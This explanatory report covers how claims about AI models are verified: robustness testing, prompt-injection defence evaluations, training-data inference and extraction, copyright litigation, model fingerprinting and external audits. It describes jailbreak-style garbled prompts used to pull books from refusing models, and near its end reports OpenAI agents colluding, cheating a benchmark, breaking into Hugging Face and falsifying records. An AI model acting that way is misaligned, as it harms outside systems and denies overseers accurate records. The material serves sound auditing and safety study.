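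As a remedy, the paper proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. In a small story-writing model, this gave meaningful limits for individual layers, but the errors for the whole model were still too large to guarantee anything useful. AI tools may make the proofs easier to write, since Ladner and Althoff used them to put their own proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. But the errors would still accumulate.

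Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proofs to check circuits, the groups of components that supposedly carry out a task. They ran a circuit alongside the full network and used a verifier to prove that the two outputs stayed close for every input in a continuous region. In their image models, circuits chosen by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. An examiner who explains a model's robustness by citing a circuit should therefore check that the circuit still matches the model when the inputs change.

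### What random tests can bound

Suppose the examiner asks the pharmacy assistant 3,000 questions drawn at random from the shop's logs, and it never recommends an overdose. Under the 3/p rule from the Pieces case, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on fewer than about 0.1% of such questions.

This evidence is useful and requires no knowledge of how the assistant works. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 overdose recommendations in a million conversations. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the examiner would need to ask about three million questions without a failure.

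The limit also applies only to questions like those in the logs. It could stop holding if the shop began to serve hospital patients, who ask about other drugs. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives a similar warning about its guarantee on how often a language model that screens messages misses an attack. The guarantee can become invalid if the mix of attacks, the users or the screening model changes, and it does not cover attackers who adapt to the defence.

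Attackers choose their questions deliberately rather than at random. Even with random questions and a failure rate of 0.1%, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A skilled attacker would learn from each reply and probably need far fewer. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it and share it, so a failure that is very rare among ordinary customers may become common among people trying to cause it.

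### Attackers who adapt

Adversarial testing looks directly for failures. One confirmed successful attack refutes a claim that such an attack is impossible, but a failed search is harder to interpret because a stronger attack might succeed. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that many defences for image classifiers had seemed to work until stronger attackers broke them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same problem in language models. It examined 12 recently published defences, ranging from added instructions to training on examples of attacks. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider tries to change what the model does for its user. Attacks adapted to each defence exposed weaknesses in all 12, and the researchers checked by hand that these attacks had not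 just exploited flaws in the scoring. The results do not rank the defences, because the original tests differed. They do suggest that a developer's own robustness figure may be high mainly because the attacks used in testing were weak.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences with an AI agent that tried to extract secrets from the defended model. The agent made more than 20,000 attacks, revising them over hundreds of rounds based on the model's responses. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also revealed all their secrets when tested with their default safety settings.

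Only output filtering held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. It uses ordinary program code to check each reply before the user sees it, so an attacker who fools the model still has to get past the code. The 15,000 attacks came from one attacker and were not a random sample of what others might try, so we can't apply the formula for random tests and conclude that fewer than 0.02% of attacks can succeed.

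The success may not carry over to every product either. Code can search a reply for a secret the developer already knows, but a model can phrase dangerous medical advice in too many ways to list. For the pharmacy assistant, a filter could extract each recommended dose and compare it with the drug database. The examiner would then have to attack the extraction step too, for example by checking whether it recognises doses written as words or as a number of tablets.

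The painkiller claim specifies ten testers, 40 hours each and access only to the chat window. If they find nothing, the result supports a claim only about attackers of that kind. The examiner should let the testers see how the defence works and change their approach as they learn, since real attackers will do both when they can. Developers sometimes cite a test by a government body or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. A bounty may receive no reports simply because no skilled attackers took part. To judge either kind of evidence, readers need to know how many people took part, how long they spent, what access they had and what counted as a success.

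### Auditing the evidence

Someone must also judge whether these tests support the claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a robustness test, which produces evidence, from a robustness audit, which assesses whether the evidence is adequate for a particular claim. In October 2026, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues published a list of what such an audit should cover.

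The researchers started with 2,890 records from academic searches, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them. In July and August 2026 they invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. They received 143 responses and kept 128. About 81% of all ratings were 4 or 5, and that share was at least 71% for every requirement.

The requirements with the most agreement were:

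| Requirement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Audit tools and procedures should work with the system's existing software and infrastructure | 88.3% |
| Auditors should check the quality of the data used in the assessment | 87.5% |
| Auditors should document the risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% |

This ranking is fragile because each requirement is only one respondent ahead of the next. Data quality had the highest average score, 4.48 out of 5. The lowest agreement, 71.9%, was for involving stakeholders according to the risks they face.

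Most of the respondents were also not experienced auditors. About four in five had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Their answers are reasonable evidence that the list makes sense to people in the field, but nobody has yet tested in real audits whether following it would uncover more faults.

The written comments may be more useful than the ratings. Several respondents objected to treating the existence of a safeguard as proof that it works. For the pharmacy assistant, an auditor should therefore ask for results with the dose filter on and off, and check that the filter does not block correct advice. Others wanted auditors to state what they had left out and to repeat the assessment after changes that could affect the claim.

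Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement, on components that other organisations supply, because two respondents identified a gap. They added it after the survey, so nobody rated it. Under this requirement, auditors should identify the outside models, data, software and services that a system depends on, assess what would happen if one of them failed or changed, and state how limited access to these components restricts their conclusion.

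The pharmacy assistant might run on another company's language model and take its maximum doses from a supplier's database. The firm could then give the examiner all its own files, but not the model's weights or the supplier's error records. The examiner could test the combined system and report how it behaved, but could not conclude that it would withstand a database error without testing one. A sensible test would be to enter a wrong maximum dose in a copy of the database and check whether the assistant or its filter detects the error. If the supplier doesn't allow this, the report should limit its conclusion to cases where the database is correct.

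## Verifying a claim about training data and model origin

The firm behind the pharmacy assistant could face three disputes about the model's history. A publisher might accuse the firm of training the model on a drug handbook without permission. The pharmacy might ask the firm to confirm that it never trained the model on customers' prescriptions. A rival might allege that the assistant is a disguised copy of the rival's model, which the firm denies.

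The publisher needs to find only one convincing trace of the handbook, and an examiner can check the rival's allegation by comparing two particular models. The pharmacy's request is the hardest to satisfy, because a model can be trained on a document without keeping any recognisable trace of it. Even if the assistant can't recite a prescription, it may have been trained on some. Evidence that the firm did not use prescriptions has to come mainly from a complete account of the training, which somebody must check for omissions.

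### Membership inference

Membership inference means estimating whether a given item was in a model's training data. It relies on models usually predicting familiar text better than new text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One of the paper's datasets contained hospital discharge records, so knowing that someone was in the data would reveal that they had been a patient.

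To test for the handbook, an examiner would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The examiner runs a passage from the handbook through the model and records the probability pᵢ that the model gave each word before seeing it.
2. The examiner calculates the loss, −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ, where n is the number of words. It is low when the model expected the words. Three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have a loss of 0.34, while 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1.54.
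3. The examiner estimates which losses this passage would have in models trained with it and in models trained without it.
4. The examiner divides one probability by the other to get a likelihood ratio. If a loss of about 0.34 occurs in 30% of models trained with the passage and 1% of models trained without it, the ratio is 30.
5. If the ratio is above a chosen cut-off, the examiner concludes that the passage was in the training data.

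Early versions skipped steps 3 and 4 and applied the same cut-off to every text's loss. This takes less computation, but it tends to flag any predictable text, including the standard warnings in every medicine leaflet.

### Why membership inference cannot prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish how often the method would accuse an innocent developer of a large commercial model. They define the false positive rate as

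Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | f trained without x]

where x is the disputed item, f the model, T the score and S the set of scores that lead to an accusation. The probability covers all the ways that training without x could have turned out. To measure it, an examiner would have to train many copies of the model without the handbook. Researchers can do this with small models of their own. With a commercial model, outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and they couldn't afford the training runs anyway.

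Researchers have instead tried to estimate the false positive rate from other texts, such as those published after the model's training ended. If the method flags 1% of these texts, the estimated rate is 1%. But newer texts mention newer events and may differ in style, so the model may predict their words less accurately than those of an older handbook, even if it trained on neither.

Choosing texts from just before and just after the training cut-off reduces this difference, but it helps only owners of texts from around that date. It can also miss real use, because a developer with a February cut-off might have last copied a website a year earlier, and nothing the site published in January would be in the data. Some developers also train on material from after the date they announce.

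A third idea is to compare the published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues respond with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, news and fan pages about Harry Potter. Similarly, websites may repeat a handbook's advice, and a model could learn the wording from them.

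Another problem is that membership inference often flags items that merely resemble a training item, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They describe how an accused firm could discredit an auditor in court by showing how badly the auditor's method performs on these similar items. Medicine leaflets resemble one another closely, so an examiner of the pharmacy assistant should expect this challenge.

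Zhang and colleagues object to using membership inference as proof. They still consider it sound for testing privacy protections in models the tester has trained, and useful for narrowing a large set of candidates before someone checks them by other means. An examiner could use it to decide which titles to search for first in the firm's files.

### Planted markers

The false positive rate is easy to calculate if the publisher makes a random choice before releasing the data. Suppose the publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of the handbook's web page. Readers never see it, but programs that collect web pages copy it. Later, an examiner measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

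A model that never trained on the page has no reason to favour the published string, so that string is as likely to come first as any other. If there are N strings and the examiner makes an accusation when the published one ranks k or better, the false positive rate is at most

k / N

A published string that ranks first therefore gives a p-value of 0.001, and one that ranks tenth gives 0.01. The calculation requires no knowledge of the training data and no further training. For any model, at most k of the strings can rank in the top k, and the publisher chose the published string at random from the full set.

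The test requires that the publisher choose the string at random and that the string be meaningless, so that nobody has a reason to quote it elsewhere. The publisher should deposit a cryptographic commitment to the string and its alternatives beforehand, to prove that it did not select them after seeing the model's scores. An examiner who tests 20 models that were not trained on the string, at the 0.001 level, has about a 2% chance of wrongly flagging at least one, so the report should give the number of models tested.

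Markers can't help with text already in circulation. A developer may also strip hidden text when cleaning its data, and a string that appears only once in the training data may have no detectable effect on the model. A poor rank is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use the page.

Watermarks spread the random choice over a whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the program that writes the text slightly favours the green ones. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green words where a human writer would use about nine. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. A model trained on such text becomes slightly more likely to use the same words, which an examiner can detect even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked. Novelists might object to a program adjusting their wording, and such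 changes would be hard to justify in instructions about doses.

### Extracting the text itself

For a text published without a marker, the best evidence is that the model can recite it. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate of this test as roughly |P| / |U|, where P is the set of prompts the examiner tries and U is the set of plausible outputs. A page of prose could continue in so many ways that |U| is far larger than any practical number of prompts. The argument fails if the prompt contains the answer or the text is predictable. For example, a model that completes "keep out of the reach of" with "children" could have learned the phrase from any of many leaflets.

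In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a book's opening words and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers sent up to 10,000 garbled versions of the instruction, with altered letters or shuffled words, until one worked. After that, they asked the model to keep going, without supplying any more of the book.

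They counted only passages of at least 100 nearly exact words that appeared in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Garbled prompts needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
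| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its result reveals little about how much of the book it had memorised. Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

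As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained. None of the models got past the opening of that novel or of *The Duchess War*, although the latter, published in 2012, came from the same widely circulated collection as the other books. A failed extraction therefore can't show whether a model never saw a book or saw it and did not memorise it.

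Reproducing a book's plot does not count as extraction, because a model could learn the plot from an encyclopedia article. GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and events but in different wording, and the researchers gave it a score of zero. Even a word-perfect passage establishes only that the passage was in the training data, not which copy the developer used or whether the developer had a licence.

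### Proof of training data

To assure the pharmacy that no prescriptions were used to train the assistant, the firm would have to account for the whole training run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call this a proof of training data, meaning any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights.

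Training begins with random weights and adjusts them as the model processes one batch of data after another. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an earlier form of the proof as a series of records

(Wᵢ, Iᵢ, Aᵢ)

where Wᵢ is a checkpoint, Iᵢ identifies the data used to reach it and Aᵢ contains whatever else is needed to repeat the step, such as the internal state of the training program. The verifier can then make three checks:

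1. **The start.** The developer commits in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights. The verifier regenerates those weights from the seed. This exposes a developer that first trained in secret on other data and began its records afterwards.
2. **Selected segments.** The verifier repeats the training between some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, using the listed data, and compares the result with the developer's. Small differences are acceptable because computers may round numbers differently.
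3. **Recent memory.** A model temporarily overfits to data it has just processed, so its loss on those items should dip at the next checkpoint. If it doesn't, the developer may have listed data that it never used.

Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on the earlier kind of proof.

Some ways to cheat remain. Repeating every segment would cost about as much as the original training, so a verifier will normally repeat only a sample. If the firm used prescriptions in c of N segments and the verifier repeats r of them at random, the chance of missing all the dishonest ones is about

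(1 − r/N)ᶜ

With 1,000 segments and 50 repeats, the verifier would miss a single dishonest segment 95% of the time. If 20 segments were dishonest, it would miss all of them about 36% of the time. The memory check would help only if the verifier had copies of the prescriptions to test.

The firm could also train a second model on the prescriptions, have it write imitation case notes, and list only those notes as training data. Every segment of training that a verifier repeated would then match the firm's record. Third, the firm could invent a different training history. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) showed that the owner of a small image model can construct a training record that leaves out a disputed item but ends at nearly the same weights. The tolerance for rounding differences makes this possible, so a verifier should set it as low as the hardware allows.

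Developers may be reluctant to reveal their checkpoints, and few could produce such a record for a model unless they had planned to before training it. Even a perfect proof would establish only which data the developer used, so an examiner would still have to read the licences.

### What courts can obtain

A court can order a developer to hand over datasets, logs and correspondence, and order its staff to testify under oath. The most extensive example is the litigation over OpenAI's training data. It began in 2023 with separate lawsuits by authors and The New York Times, and now combines more than a dozen cases before a judge in Manhattan.

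In November 2024, lawyers for the newspapers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data on machines that OpenAI provided. They reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results on one machine, apparently by accident. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names and folders, so the lawyers could no longer use them to trace where the articles had been used. An examiner who searches a developer's data should keep a separate copy of the results.

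The court also ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had offered to search them by keyword and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the full order in January 2026, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). The full sample is better evidence because the plaintiffs do not have to trust OpenAI's search.

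OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in that sample, or about one in 830,000 conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which summarizes the company's October 2026 brief. The figure indicates how often ChatGPT recites articles to ordinary users, who rarely ask it to continue a text exactly, so it is not evidence that OpenAI left the articles out of training.

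In the same brief, OpenAI states that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' websites. To verify this, an examiner would need the list, the dates when OpenAI applied it and the data from before and after the filtering. The examiner should also look for copies of the articles on other sites, which a list of the publishers' own addresses would miss.

Even a court depends partly on what a developer says it can search. In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. According to CNA's *New York Times-led group asks court to sanction OpenAI*, they allege that OpenAI told the court it had no tools to search its datasets and logs for their material, although an employee later testified that it had done so several times. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the allegations false and denied misrepresenting its ability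 to search.

The judge has not yet decided whether training on the articles was fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without a licence. On 6 November 2026 he accepted 56 briefs from outside parties (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Nobody could test that many works by extraction, so the developer's records are the only practical evidence for most of them.

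Records mattered even more in the authors' case against Anthropic, because inspecting Claude's weights would not have revealed where the company got its books. In June 2025 the court found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It considered the training fair use, but not building a library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, which the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) describes as the biggest copyright settlement in the field so far. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors had not shown that Claude could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

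A German court has accepted a model's outputs as evidence of memorisation. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, and on 11 November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised them. Simple requests, such as asking for the words of a named song, had produced long, nearly exact passages, which the court considered too complex to be a coincidence. But according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The ruling is therefore not a precedent for proving disputed use from outputs alone.

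The ruling matters because it addresses the legal status of the weights. The court held that memorised lyrics count as a copy even if the model stores them only as probabilities, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining does not cover such copies, as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains. OpenAI has appealed. It says the court misunderstood the technology because models learn statistical patterns and do not store copies that anyone can simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026).

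The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case against the AI music company Suno. It found that Suno had trained its model on works GEMA represents and ordered the company to disclose documents about how it used them. Suno has said it will appeal. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* contrasts the decision with Getty Images v. Stability AI, an English ruling of November 2025 that took a different view of what counts as a copy.

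### The EU's public summary

Lawsuits cover only the developers that are sued, but the EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary must list the large public datasets used and name the programs that collected web pages. It must also list the top 10% of the domains they collected from. Small companies may instead list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The developer must disclose whether it trained on data from users of its own services, which bears directly on the pharmacy's question. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to count as its provider has to describe only the data it added.

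The template asks for less detail about some sources, to protect trade secrets. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the content of summaries, though it can act on complaints. A summary is therefore another claim by the developer, but it can still help an examiner by putting the developer on record. If the firm's summary denied using customers' data and an examiner then extracted a customer's prescription from the model, the firm could no longer say it had been misunderstood.

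Compliance has been slow. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although smaller open-source developers had published good ones (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*). By early August, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and thought about 20 were missing. It reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no company had named the specific websites it collects from, although the template asks for them. Most companies cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so publishers could not check whether their pages were included.

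On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty. Later that month, it sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that ignores the questions or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

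### Whether one model derives from another

In 2025 an anonymous group accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model by Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), measured how widely the weights vary in each layer and compared the resulting patterns between models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had very similar patterns despite their different designs. The patterns of two of Alibaba's own models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, differed much more.

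Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by continuing to train another company's model. Critics of the method objected that it also makes some unrelated models look alike. As with membership inference, a striking resemblance means little until someone has measured how often it occurs between independent models, and one pair of dissimilar Alibaba models isn't enough to establish that rate.

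Part of the paper's argument is also circular. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and the paper concludes that its fingerprint survives that much further training, which follows only if Pangu began as Qwen. The paper acknowledges that the two models divide text into tokens differently. This makes a simple copy less likely but does not rule out a copy that Huawei adapted and retrained.

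A different statistic partly supports the idea that such patterns last. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) measured how much the number of dimensions a model uses varies from layer to layer. This figure changed by at most 10% when developers turned several base models into finished ones, and by less than 5% when Alibaba trained a Qwen model further on code or mathematics. But it fell by 53% from its peak during the main training of another model, OLMo-2-7B, so a long enough training run might erase the pattern. A useful fingerprint must also differ between unrelated models, and persistence alone doesn't show that it does. The published comparison is a good reason to ask Huawei for its training records, but it does not prove copying.

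*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a sounder approach that produces a p-value. The units in a hidden layer have no natural order. If a developer shuffles them and rearranges the connecting weights to match, the model's outputs stay the same. In two models trained independently, unit 17 of one should therefore be no more similar to unit 17 of the other than to any other unit in that layer. If one model began as a copy of the other, the units will usually still be in the same order, so units in the same position will be alike.

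The examiner measures the resemblance, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures it again after each shuffle. As with shuffled labels, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and k is the number that match at least as well as the original order. If none of 999 shuffles does, the p-value is 0.001.

Fisher's method, a standard statistical technique, combines the p-values pₗ from all the layers into

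X = −2 Σ ln pₗ

When 32 layers each have an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, X is about 147. If the layers' results are independent, unrelated models would produce a value that high only about twice in 100 million comparisons. The paper checked its tests on 21 models that share Llama-7B's design and whose developers had documented which model came from which.

A dishonest developer could defeat the simple test by shuffling the model's units before release. The paper therefore adds a more robust test, which first pairs units that behave alike. Comparing the two models' outputs would not provide the same kind of p-value, because shuffling the units doesn't change the outputs, so the examiner would have nothing to compare them with.

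These tests need the weights of both models. If the firm and its rival won't share their weights with each other, a third party could run the comparison, using attestation to confirm that the firm supplied the weights it actually uses. A result consistent with independence would support the firm's denial only if the test reliably detects copies even after training as heavy as the assistant's.

The rival may also have distillation in mind, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs. The two models need not share any weights, so they could appear independent in a weight comparison. The firm should therefore state separately that it did not start from the rival's weights and that it did not train on the rival's outputs. The examiner would have to check the second statement against the firm's records, because it is a claim about training data.

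## Judging an institutional audit

Only the developer's own records can show whether it trained a model on a rival's outputs. A pharmacy cannot read those records, so it has to rely on an auditor who has. What the auditor's report is worth depends on the tests and also on the terms under which the auditor worked. Readers should ask five questions about those terms:

1. Who chose the scope? If the firm behind the pharmacy assistant asks an auditor to check only its advice to adults, a clean report is no evidence about its advice for children.
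2. Who paid? An auditor who hopes for another contract from the firm has a reason to be lenient.
3. What did the firm withhold? Hiding a document from the auditor makes the conclusion less reliable. Showing it to the auditor but not to the public makes the conclusion harder for anyone else to check.
4. Who could edit the report? A firm with the right to remove trade secrets may be tempted to remove an embarrassing passage as well.
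5. Could the auditor have published a negative finding? Suppose auditors examine 20 assistants and find serious faults in eight. If every firm can block publication, readers may see 12 clean reports and wrongly conclude that such assistants are nearly always safe.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that present its case for how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has reviewed several of them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's safety policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review. Anthropic also writes the reports, so it largely decides which risks and evidence a review will cover.

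The first review, in October 2025, was a pilot. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that METR saw drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge both Anthropic's argument and what was withheld from the public.

In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, one covering the version of 11 February and the other a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR (2026) included an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. This is good practice because, if a criticism disappears from the later review, readers can find out whether the developer improved its report or the auditor softened its opinion. METR thought that the revised report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that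 more analysis would have improved it in places.

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's own earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

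On this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. But it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In an updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged the report's support inadequate.

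A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not learn that Anthropic had failed to make its case. The FTC's advertising rule also distinguishes true claims from supported ones. The May review also shows that METR could publish criticism under this arrangement, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR concluded that a model was dangerous.

Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August 2026, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published a review of the report's section on this risk on 20 October. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi described METR as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low, which resembles the outcome in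 May.

### When the public cannot see the evidence

On 5 November, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR staff had spent 11 weeks interviewing employees and examining the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but called that number very uncertain.

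In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, because people answered quickly and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. In May it had been just as sceptical of a survey that suggested low risk, so its standard for surveys doesn't seem to depend on which conclusion a survey supports.

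Outsiders can check little of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. For example, METR said it had seen no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot form their own view.

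Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This reason is plausible, but it could justify withholding almost any fact about how Anthropic trains its models, and readers cannot tell whether Anthropic cut more than it needed to.

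An auditor can reduce this problem by stating how much the missing material mattered. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. But METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of them had removed anything important to its conclusions. Companies had broad control over confidential evidence in both projects, but readers' understanding suffered much more in November. Readers therefore can't tell from an audit's terms alone how much they have lost, so every redacted report should include such a statement.

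### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Three outsiders, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators were able to publish these findings even though they were embarrassing for OpenAI.

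The investigators limited their work to seven agreed questions and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. They also did not check OpenAI's own report on the incident, which they had not seen before its publication. Their work is therefore good evidence about what the agents did that week, but it does not show that OpenAI has fixed the problem. METR's proposed method for investigating such incidents would also cover the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

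OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and enough access to AI models for the investigators to analyse the transcripts quickly. The agents had falsified parts of some of the records the investigators examined. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as carefully as other security-critical infrastructure.

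OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. These changes are harder for readers to assess than redactions, which can leave a visible gap, because readers can't see the earlier wording. Auditors could address this by publishing the developer's comments, or by finalizing the text of their main findings before the developer reads them.

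### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and so can follow a model's development and notice problems that no agreed list of questions would have covered. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace of improvement and promised to admit independent evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would also expand outside evaluators' access.

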